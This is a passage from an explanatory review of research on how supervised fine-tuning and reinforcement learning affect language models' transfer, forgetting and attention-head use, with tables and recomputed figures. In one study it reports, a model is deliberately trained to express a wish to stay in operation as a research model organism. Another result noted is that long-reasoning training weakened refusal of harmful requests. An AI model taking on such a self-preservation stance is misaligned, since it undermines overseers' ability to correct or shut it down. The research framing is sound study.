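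Training length matters too: Ren and colleagues reproduced the limited transfer with short training, but longer training gave a different outcome.

### The transferability index

To compare many models, Huan and colleagues summarised each group of benchmarks in one number. For each benchmark, they divide the change in score by the base model's score, and then average these relative gains over the group:

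$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Here $R_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$ and $n_g$ is the number of benchmarks in group $g$. A transferability index of 50 means the average relative gain in that group was half the gain in mathematics. If mathematics improved, a negative index means an average loss in the group.

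For SFT with thinking, the relative gains in mathematics are 300%, 298%, 41% and −10%, an average of 157%. In other reasoning they are 31%, −26%, 541% and −7%, an average of 135%. The index is the second average as a percentage of the first, or about 86. The 2025 version of the paper lists it as 68.6, which is also this model's ACPBench score and may have been copied into the wrong column. The index for RL is listed as 79.6 but should be about 84.

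| Index | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, as printed | 68.6 | 741.5 | 79.6 |
| Other reasoning, recomputed | 85.7 | 741.5 | 83.9 |
| Other reasoning, without ACPBench | −0.5 | −24.9 | 15.0 |
| Non-reasoning, as printed | −41.2 | −250.2 | 29.3 |
| Non-reasoning, without CoQA | −37.4 | −246.7 | 4.6 |

With the arithmetic corrected, SFT is slightly ahead of RL on other reasoning. But almost the whole index comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7%. All three trained models scored between 65% and 70% on this test, so the base model may have scored low only because it didn't give its answers in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the index shows no transfer for SFT and a little for RL. The average score on the other three benchmarks rose by 0.9 percentage points with SFT and by 9.5 with RL.

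CoQA has a similar effect on the non-reasoning index. The base model scored 10.0% on CoQA, so RL's rise to 28.2% counts as a 182% gain. Without CoQA, RL's index drops from 29.3 to 4.6, while the index for SFT with thinking barely changes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that SFT harmed performance on these tests than that RL improved it.

A small gain in mathematics can also inflate the index, because the formula divides by that gain. This is why SFT without thinking has the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5. For the comparison of more than 20 released models, the sign of the index is more informative than its size.

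### Training on the model's own answers

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Huan and colleagues changed their explanation. They now identify on-policy training, in which the model learns from text it generated itself, as the key to transfer between subjects. On this account, the source of the training text matters more than whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning.

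One possible reason is that SFT trains a model to match the wording of the given answers, even when the model could already solve the problem. RL accepts any correct wording, as in the 7 × 8 example from the first section. Over thousands of long solutions, learning a teacher's habits of wording and reasoning could change a model in many ways unrelated to mathematics.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. Under its assumptions, a model trained with SFT uses only the strategies shown in its training solutions, whereas RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems. In the paper's experiments, SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base. The paper attributes this difference to the closer match between the two Qwen models. After SFT, Qwen3-14B-Base also beat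 the RL models on GPQA-Diamond.

The two methods also differ in how they measure the distance between the model's distribution of answers, $\pi_\theta$, and an ideal one, $\pi^*$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is not symmetric, so the order matters:

$$\text{SFT: } \sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

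SFT weights each answer by how often the ideal model would give it, so the trained model has to assign some probability to every kind of answer in the data, even if that means lowering the probability of other answers. RL, in the common form that penalises drift from the starting model, weights each answer by how often the model itself gives it, so the model can produce only one good kind of answer.

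This contrast suggests that RL should forget more than SFT, because it concentrates probability in fewer places. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested this expectation in a simulation where one bell curve stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, RL lost slightly more of the old knowledge (0.70 of the overlap, against 0.64 for SFT). When the model had two curves, RL moved one to the new task and left the other almost untouched, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. The team considers two curves closer to a real language model, which already has many separate abilities. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

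### Gains on the training task and losses elsewhere

Chen and colleagues then measured gains and drops separately in real models. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time: IFEval, MMLU, or Countdown, an arithmetic game. They defined the gain as the rise in accuracy on that task and the drop as the average fall across the other two tasks, the MATH benchmark, and two safety tests. For SFT, they trained the models on answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, keeping only the correct ones.

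| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL reduced performance on other tasks only slightly, even when it greatly improved the trained task, as on Countdown, so these small drops don't just reflect weaker training. SFT improved performance on IFEval more than RL did, but it also reduced performance on the other tasks more.

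The team also tested other possible reasons for the difference. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model had little effect, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, mostly learned less than those trained with the standard one, but they also forgot little, with a drop of at most 7.7 points. This leaves on-policy data as the main candidate.

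A more direct test kept SFT but changed who wrote the answers. Training on correct answers written by the starting model still caused a lot of forgetting. A learning rate ten times smaller reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less, even with more passes over the data. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task. This suggests that preventing forgetting requires updating the training answers as the model changes.

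*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps ordinary SFT but resamples the data to make it more on-policy. It also describes earlier work that found more forgetting in models whose answers had moved further from the base model's. This relation didn't always hold in experiments by Chen and colleagues. Lin and colleagues kept the model close to its starting point during SFT, which helped with new rules, but less than varied prompts did. Distance from the base model may be more a sign of forgetting than a cause of it.

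### Text close to the model's own

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, kept the content of the training answers as constant as they could and varied the writer. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to show one of two traits: concern for animals or a wish to stay in operation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of each answer, and different models then rewrote it to make the reasons more explicit. The table gives GPQA-Diamond scores, averaged over three training runs.

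| Who rewrote the answers | Animal welfare | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the same family | 67.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet-5 | 57.1 to 60.4 across both writers and traits | |

The model scored between 72.7% and 74.2% before training. Every version lowered its score, but text from outside the Qwen family lowered it far more. The drop was larger when the text was more unexpected to the model, and it didn't track how capable the writer was. The writers also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that unexpected wording caused the drop.

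The gap didn't appear on every test. In the animal-welfare experiment, MMLU scores showed no clear difference between writers, and MATH scores fell by similar amounts whoever had written the text. With only 400 questions each, these tests could have missed a small gap, but they should have shown a general loss of ability as large as the one on GPQA.

In a second experiment, training Qwen3-32B only on 9,963 answers by Anthropic's Claude lowered its GPQA score from about 70% to 48%. When the training data also included 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests, the score was 68.7%. With Sonnet's answers to the same requests instead, it was 38.9%, though this comparison comes from a single run. The benefit therefore came from Qwen having written the added answers, not from the extra requests.

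Part of the loss again came from the model not finishing its answers. In a related run with full fine-tuning, the trained model gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original model. It also did worse than the original on the questions it did finish, so unfinished answers don't explain all of the loss.

These results partly conflict with those of Chen and colleagues. Training on answers that the model had written beforehand preserved most of its ability in one study but not in the other. The Llama models also forgot more than the Qwen models did, even though a larger model from the Llama family had written the answers. The studies differ in models, tasks and training settings, and no experiment has yet separated these factors. Training on text close to the model's own seems to help, but researchers don't know how close the text has to be.

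### Losing old abilities and gaining new ones

A score on an unseen task can fall because the model has lost an ability. It can stay level because the model has gained nothing, or because a gain and a loss cancel out. Most evidence for the on-policy account concerns losses. Chen and colleagues started with models that already had the abilities being tested and measured how much remained after training. De la Fuente and Conmy did the same with GPQA, a science benchmark, using training data that taught no science.

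SFT compares better with RL on gains. In the table from Huan and colleagues, science scores rose by 13.3 points after SFT with thinking and by 15.1 after RL, a difference well within the noise on 198 questions. SFT can also teach methods that a model wouldn't find by itself, whereas RL can only reward answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. In the Sokoban experiment of Lin and colleagues, Llama solved 58% of the puzzles with two boxes after SFT with both changes to the data, and 5% after RL.

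For the same reason, a model may learn less from text in its own style. Training Qwen3.5-4B on answers it had rewritten itself preserved more of its GPQA score than training it on GPT-4.1's answers, but instilled both traits less strongly.

*One-Token Rollout* (2025) offers some evidence that on-policy training also helps models learn more. Its method adds an on-policy element to SFT and beat ordinary SFT on mathematics, code and general reasoning. However, a model could also score higher by losing less of what it already knew. The strongest test would use tasks on which the base model scores near zero even with good prompts and a fair grader, because it would have almost nothing to lose on them.

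RL doesn't guarantee transfer to other subjects either. Hu et al. (2026), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared released RL models with their base models and trained models with RL on single subjects. In both cases, the models improved greatly on tasks similar to their training data, but the gains carried over inconsistently to other subjects and could vanish where the reasoning followed a different pattern.

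## When does training on long worked solutions help other subjects?

Training on long mathematics solutions can raise scores in science and programming if the base model is strong, the solutions are good and training lasts long enough. In the clearest case, a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics problems gained about 20 points on science questions and 18 on programming. Smaller models usually gain less. Instruction following improves in some models and gets worse in others.

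### Eight passes instead of one

Ren and colleagues suspected that some earlier studies had found poor transfer because they stopped training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought, which include trial approaches, checks and backtracking before the final answer. After one pass through the data, the model's MATH500 score had risen from 77.8% to 90.5%, but its LiveCodeBench score had risen only from 37.5% to 42.2%, and its IFEval score had dropped from 64.2% to 54.3%. Its GPQA-Diamond score was 44.6%, slightly above the base model's, which the paper gives as 44.1% in its main results and 41.8% in the appendix.

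After eight passes, scores had reached 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond and 68.9% on IFEval. The team ran this experiment with three random seeds, and the table shows the average scores at different points in training. One pass takes 80 steps.

| Step | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Length of GPQA answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
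| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

At step 20, all four scores were well below the base model's. The programming score recovered within the first pass, but the IFEval score took more than two passes. The final gains on programming and science are more than four standard errors, while the gain on IFEval is less than two.

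Early stopping may explain some of the losses that Huan and colleagues found after SFT, but probably not all of them. Their model got better at science and worse at programming, a combination that doesn't appear at any checkpoint in this run.

### Why scores fall first

Much of the early fall probably comes from unfinished answers. The tests cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, so an average length of 23,300 suggests that many science answers hit the limit. In one geometry example from step 40, the model derives an unmanageable equation, repeatedly writes that it is stuck, and reaches the limit. At step 640, it solves the same problem in two ways, gets different results, and finds and corrects the arithmetic error that caused the difference.

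The team also counted phrases that signal backtracking, such as "wait" and "double-check", in the GPQA answers. At step 80, wrong answers contained 26.8 of these phrases per 1,000 tokens and right answers contained 12.3. By step 640, the rates had fallen to about 10 and 9. The model seems to have learned the phrases before it learned to use them well, though a word count can't show whether it actually checked its work.

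Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, found a similar fall and recovery when they varied the amount of data instead of the length of training. They trained nine instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 8,000 to 220,000 long mathematics solutions, and averaged the scores on three mathematics tests. With 8,000 solutions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 50% to 45%, and Gemma-3-1B lost about three quarters of its original score. The 14B model exceeded its original score with 16,000 solutions. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B did not recover even with 220,000.

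Luo and colleagues propose that models first imitate the style of long reasoning, and that errors then have more chances to build up in the longer answers. After training on 8,000 solutions, the share of the Qwen models' answers that contained reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. To see why length could hurt, suppose each step is right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A 15-step solution then succeeds 86% of the time, and a 100-step solution 37%. Real models can catch some mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

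The team tested the idea with 400 arithmetic expressions of 5 to 15 operations, which take little knowledge to solve. After training on 8,000 solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 30% and its average answer grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. Answers were limited to 16,384 tokens, so with that average, at most about a fifth of them can have been cut off. That is probably too few to explain the whole drop.

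Larger batches, as well as more data, could explain the recovery. The team raised the batch size from 8 to 128 as the datasets grew, while the number of training steps stayed between about 3,000 and 4,000. Larger batches make each step less noisy, which alone could have made training more stable.

SFT can also improve the results of later RL, even when the model scores low right after SFT. Three small Qwen models did better with RL after SFT on 128,000 long solutions than with RL alone. This included the 0.5B model, whose score had dropped after SFT. RL after SFT on only 8,000 solutions gave worse results than RL alone.

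Much of the improvement in Kopiczko and colleagues' models came from finishing more answers. The researchers broke down Olmo3-7B's GPQA results for three of their training schedules.

| Different examples | Passes | Finished answers (%) | Correct, of all answers (%) | Correct, of finished answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 30.8 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
| 12,800 | 4 | 61.6 | 28.2 | 45.7 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 98.6 | 40.0 | 40.6 |

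The overall score tripled, while accuracy on finished answers hardly changed, although the model may again have finished the easier questions first.

Qwen3-14B's science score rose from about 42% to 63% after training. The base model's answers averaged only 1,000 tokens, so the length limit can't have cut off many of them, and finishing more answers can't explain so large a rise. The rise must reflect either better reasoning or a base score that understated the model's ability, for example because the model hadn't yet learned the expected answer format.

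### Repeating problems or adding new ones

Ren and colleagues asked whether the extra passes helped because the model saw the same solutions again or because it trained for longer. They compared three schedules of 640 steps each.

| Different problems | Passes | Batch size | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
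| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

Training on 2,500 problems eight times beat training on 20,000 problems once on all four tests, by 13 points in science. Both schedules used batches of 32 and processed the same total number of examples. Training on all 20,000 problems eight times did better still, which the team credits to the greater variety of problems. But that run also processed eight times as many examples as the other two, so the extra training could account for the difference.

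Kopiczko and colleagues also found that repetition helps, and they looked for a sign of when to stop. They measured how often the model's top prediction matched the next token in its training solutions. For Olmo3-7B, this figure was 76% after one pass, 92% after 8 and 100% after 32, and the average test score stopped improving at about the time the model had memorised the solutions. Qwen3-4B did best slightly earlier, when 96% of its predictions matched.

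Meanwhile, the loss on held-out solutions rose, which would normally be a sign of overfitting. But a model can get worse at predicting someone else's solution while solving more problems itself, so loss is a poor measure of transfer here, although He and colleagues preferred it for tracking progress on short answers.

Repetition caused no extra forgetting on MMLU. Several passes over 200 examples lowered the score less than one pass over a larger set did. The MMLU score came from comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so unfinished answers can't have affected it.

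More data helped only when the solutions came from a good enough teacher. With solutions from Qwen3-8B, quadrupling the number of updates to 25,600 raised Olmo3-7B's best average score from 26.1% to 35.5%. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the best score fell from 21.6% to 20.8%.

Training can also go on too long. Ren and colleagues extended training to 16 passes with three learning-rate schedules. When the learning rate shrank during the run, as in the main experiment, results stayed about as good as after eight passes. A constant rate led to some late drops in performance, mainly on IFEval, where the final score was 60.9%.

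Doubling the constant rate did much more damage. The LiveCodeBench score rose to 51.3% by step 320, then fell to 30.9%, below the base model's score. AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to 37.0% over the same period, and answers grew longer again. MATH500 was still at 90.7%, so a team checking only that test could have missed the problem.

These runs also suggest that the early fall depends on the schedule. At the usual learning rate, 16-pass training never lowered programming or science scores by more than three points at a saved checkpoint, while IFEval still fell by more than 20. The team saved no checkpoints between steps 20 and 40, so it could have missed a short drop in programming or science.

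### What the solutions contain

The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base on five datasets of about 20,000 examples each, using the same schedule, to find out which part of the data matters.

| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
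| Same problems, final write-up only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Same problems, NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Code, long reasoning | 95.7 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.7 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on only the final write-ups, without the reasoning that comes before them, is a useful control for format because it still teaches the model to give a complete answer in the expected format. This training raised programming scores by about three points and science scores by about four. Including the long reasoning added another 15 points on each, so most of the gain doesn't come from format.

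The comparison doesn't show which feature of the long reasoning helps. Long solutions contain far more training text, and they lead the model to write more when tested, about 9,000 tokens per science question instead of 1,700. The benefit for programming disappeared in Qwen3-8B, which scored 31.0% when trained with the long reasoning and 31.8% when trained without it.

Training on long reasoning also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests. Training on the final write-ups alone weakened it much less.

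The NuminaMath solutions are short, human-written and uneven, and some skip steps. Training on them lowered every score in the table, and programming fell by 17 points. Ren and colleagues attribute this to poor quality and warn that such data can make SFT look harmful. An unfamiliar style could also explain some of the losses, because text from outside a model's family can cause more forgetting, as the previous section described. The final write-ups, by contrast, came from Qwen3-32B, whose style is probably closer to that of the model being trained.

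Training on long code solutions raised AIME 2024 scores by 45.6 points, almost as much as the 51.3 points from long mathematics solutions. Training on mathematics solutions produced 60% of the programming gain that code solutions did. This agrees with the earlier evidence that code helps mathematics more than the reverse. However, the comparison relies on only one training run on code, and the paper's list of filtering steps for the code data doesn't include a check of each problem's subject.

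### Training on theorems

In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on ordinary solutions by leaving the problems out of the training data. They argue that SFT on problems and solutions teaches models to link certain words with certain steps. For example, a model may apply the Pythagorean theorem to a triangle with no right angle because the problem mentions a "right angle" somewhere else.

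They extracted about 6,400 rules from the MATH training set and 3,800 from GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Each entry states when a theorem applies, gives counterexamples, and explains which objects in a problem play which role. The team added more than 8,000 chains that combine two to five theorems, then trained instruction-tuned models with LoRA. These are the MATH500 scores:

| Model | No further training | Problems and solutions | Theorems |
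|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |

The smallest model's gain of 8.8 points is almost three standard errors. Theorem training helped less with simple arithmetic, raising scores by about one or two points. Training on text alone raised the GeoQA score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also reads images, from 49.5% to 66.9%, but the 3B version's score hardly changed.

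Part of theorem training's advantage may come from not changing how the model answers, since it contains no worked answers to imitate. In the paper's examples, models trained on problems and solutions skip steps and give much shorter answers than the original models. A fairer comparison would use full solutions written by a model, like the write-ups that raised Qwen3-14B's MATH500 score.

Correct answers also don't prove that a model applied the theorems properly. In one of the paper's successful examples, the model expands $(2x-10)^3$ and writes $400x$ instead of $600x$. It then gives the correct factors of the equation, which don't follow from its working, so it may have recalled or guessed them. All the tests are mathematical, so this experiment doesn't show whether learning theorems helps with other subjects.

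### Countdown and the transfer of procedure

Training on Countdown is almost the opposite of training on theorems, because it teaches a way of working but hardly any subject knowledge. The player combines a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 38, a solver might try 3 × 5 + 7 = 22, then 3 × 7 + 5 = 26, and finally 5 × 7 + 3 = 38. The long solutions that Ren and colleagues used contain many attempts, checks and changes of direction, but no geometry, science or programming.

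Even so, long solutions to the game raised Qwen3-14B's score on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 41.7%, while real mathematics problems with short solutions raised it only to 17.0%. The model can't have learned the geometry and number theory that AIME requires from the game, so it must have known them already and learned to use them better. On AIME, science and programming, training on the game produced between a third and a half of the gain from training on long mathematics solutions. The game's gains on science and programming are each only about two standard errors.

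InternLM2.5-20B-Base, a larger model from another family, improved much less after training on the game. Its MATH500 score rose from 53.7% to 54.5% and its AIME 2024 score from 1.7% to 2.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had too little mathematical knowledge for the new procedures to help. Its MATH500 answers grew from about 1,300 to 7,900 tokens with little gain in accuracy, so length alone is unlikely to have produced the gains in Qwen3-14B.

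Lack of knowledge is only one possible explanation, though. The same InternLM model reached 80.3% on MATH500 after training on long mathematics solutions. The solutions may have taught it mathematics it lacked, or it may have needed to see the procedures applied to mathematics before it could use them there. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Qwen3's pretraining data might also have included long reasoning, in which case training on the game only brought out a style the model had already learned. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the older Qwen2.5-14B-Base improved too, and it was released in 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 made long reasoning text widely available. Its score rose from 65.7% to 83.6% on MATH500 and from 17.6% to 34.4% on LiveCodeBench.

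The Countdown results are good evidence that procedures can transfer without subject knowledge in the training data, but they don't show that procedures are enough by themselves. The large gains all occurred in Qwen models, and training on the game lowered IFEval scores in most of those models.

### Model size and family

The team also trained other base models on the long mathematics solutions, again for eight passes. Each cell shows the scores before and after training.

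| Base model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 74.5 → 92.9 | 7.8 → 43.8 | 31.6 → 50.2 | 55.2 → 42.3 |
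| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7 → 80.3 | 17.6 → 26.0 | 20.9 → 41.4 | 51.1 → 46.9 |
| Gemma3-27B | 26.3 → 89.1 | 4.7 → 21.5 | 8.2 → 50.3 | 36.2 → 38.5 |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did better after training, and only the 14B model gained much in programming. The 1.7B model got worse on all four tests. Its science answers still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end of training, so most of them probably never finished. In one example, it found the right candidates early and then repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached the length limit.

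The team compared how well the trained 1.7B and 14B models predicted 11 of the training solutions, to see what the small model had failed to learn. The 14B model was especially likely to do better on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction. This suggests that the small model had trouble learning when to change direction, though 11 solutions are a small sample.

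Some of the other gains look larger than they are. Four of the seven base models scored below 25% on GPQA-Diamond, the level expected from guessing, so part of their improvement must come from simply giving a usable answer. Granite's IFEval score fell by almost 13 points, so the recovery seen in Qwen3-14B does not happen in every model.

The model that writes the solutions (the teacher) can matter as much as the size of the model trained on them. Qwen3-8B scored 42.1% on LiveCodeBench after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, compared with 31.0% after training on Qwen3-32B's. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 55.0% and 48.5% respectively. Solutions from a model's own family therefore don't always transfer better. With Qwen3-14B, the two teachers led to similar programming scores, but DeepSeek-R1's solutions led to a lower science score (57.9%) than Qwen3-32B's.

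### A matched comparison with RL

Finally, the team trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems with GRPO, an RL method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and learns from those that score above the group's average. They matched the batch size, the maximum answer length and the number of updates, and tried two ways of rewarding the correct format.

| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
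|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on long solutions | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, format rewarded only in correct answers | 19.7 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 65.9 |
| GRPO, format always rewarded | 17.0 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 69.7 |

SFT did much better than GRPO on mathematics, programming and science, but Ren and colleagues don't claim that it is better in general. They didn't match the amount of computation or generated text across the two methods, and GRPO's results depend heavily on the reward and other settings. SFT also had the advantage of learning from a stronger model's solutions.

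The GRPO runs were probably weak examples of RL. They reached at most 19.7% on AIME 2024, whereas Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with RL from the same base model. Even so, the better GRPO run raised programming scores by 6.5 points and science scores by at least 7, while gaining only 5 points on AIME.

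## How is the use of attention heads measured before and after fine-tuning?

Researchers can estimate how much an attention head matters to a task from its attention weights and the gradient of the loss. One team compared these estimates before and after SFT and found that influence became more evenly spread across heads, that mathematics and code relied on similar heads, and that the pattern changed fastest at the start of training. But the estimates depend on the loss, which training lowers, so some of the measured change may come from better predictions rather than changes in how the model uses the heads.

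Zhao, Du and colleagues introduced this analysis in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns* (2024). They presented it at a conference under a new title, *Analyzing the Rapid Generalization of SFT* (2025). This is a different group from Zhao, Fang and colleagues, who pretrained models with and without standalone programs.

The team wanted to explain why a few thousand examples are enough to teach a model a simple task. They assumed that pretraining gives heads different functions and that SFT quickly adapts the model by drawing on different heads. Earlier research had shown that removing certain heads damages particular tasks. Individual parameters seemed less promising to study, because a model has billions of them and SFT changes them only slightly.

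### From an attention matrix to one number

The method gives each head a score in four steps:

1. Run the model on an example and record the head's attention matrix and the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of the matrix. This is the rate at which the loss would change if that attention weight rose slightly and the others stayed the same.
3. Multiply each attention weight by its gradient and add up the products.
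4. Average the result over all the examples in a dataset.

For head $h$ in layer $l$, the paper writes this as

$$AL_{l,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Gamma_{l,h}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial \Gamma_{l,h}}$$

where $\Gamma_{l,h}$ is the attention matrix, $L(x_i)$ is the loss on example $x_i$, and $N$ is the number of examples. The paper calls the score an activation level. The activation pattern is the table of all the scores, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its pattern has 1,024 numbers.

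Here is an example with a text of two tokens:

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Gamma} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 \\ -0.5 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four products are 0, 0, −0.15 and 0.07, and their sum is −0.08. The gradient of 0.2 contributes nothing because the first token can't attend to the second, so that attention weight is zero.

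The product estimates how the loss would change without the head. Switching the head off is equivalent to lowering all its attention weights to zero. If the loss changed at a constant rate as the weights fell, it would rise by 0.08, which is the sum with its sign reversed. A negative sum therefore suggests that the head reduces the loss, and a positive sum suggests that it increases the loss.

This kind of straight-line estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), which inspired the method, also uses this expansion, but it keeps a separate score for each entry of the attention matrix and averages over the heads in a layer. Its scores show how information moves between tokens. Zhao and colleagues instead sum the entries within each head, so their scores show which heads matter on a task, but not what those heads attend to.

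### With or without minus signs

The formula in the 2024 preprint doesn't settle how to treat negative products. Read literally, it multiplies two matrices, which gives another matrix instead of a single number. In the example, the result is

$$\Gamma^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Gamma} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.15 & 0.23 \\ -0.35 & 0.07 \end{pmatrix}$$

The formula may simply omit the sum of the diagonal, which would make the head's score −0.08. But the accompanying text mentions the absolute values of the attention scores. Attention weights are never negative, so taking their absolute values would change nothing. If the team took the absolute values of the products instead, the head's score would be 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22.

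Signed products let a head's helpful and harmful effects cancel out, so a head that lowers the loss on half the examples and raises it by the same amount on the other half would score zero. Taking absolute values would give a high score to that head, and also to one that only raised the loss.

Signed scores would also make comparisons before and after training hard to interpret. Each head's output passes through a weight matrix before the layer adds it to the hidden state, and doubling that matrix has the same effect as doubling the head's output. Full fine-tuning adjusts the matrix to lower the loss. If training continued until no small adjustment helped, every head's signed score would average zero on the training data, even if the model depended heavily on the head. Training usually stops before that point, but it would still tend to push signed scores toward zero.

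The scores seem to be non-negative, because two of the paper's statistics divide by the sum or mean of all the scores, which could be close to zero if positive and negative scores cancelled out. The results below are easiest to interpret if the scores are non-negative.

### Three models and seven datasets

The team used three base models: Llama 3 8B, Google's Gemma 7B, and OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. They tested them on seven datasets:

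- **Mathematics:** GSM8K and MATH.
- **Code:** CodeSearchNet, which pairs functions with descriptions, and SGSM, which has elementary mathematics problems solved in code.
- **Text reasoning:** HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC.

They used full fine-tuning with a learning rate of one millionth, then compared each model's activation patterns before and after training.

Three statistics describe how evenly influence is spread across the heads. The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between two heads' scores, divided by the mean score. It is 0 when all heads score the same and close to 1 when one head has nearly all of the total. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Kurtosis rises when a few scores are very far from the rest, and is 3 for a bell curve.

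| Model | Gini coefficient | Coefficient of variation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.50 → 0.33 | 1.19 → 0.71 | 95.4 → 39.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.48 → 0.38 | 1.71 → 1.23 | 241.0 → 130.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.42 → 0.38 | 1.06 → 0.82 | 50.7 → 24.2 |

All three statistics fell in every model, so the scores became more even. But the kurtosis was still far above 3 after training, which means a few heads continued to stand out.

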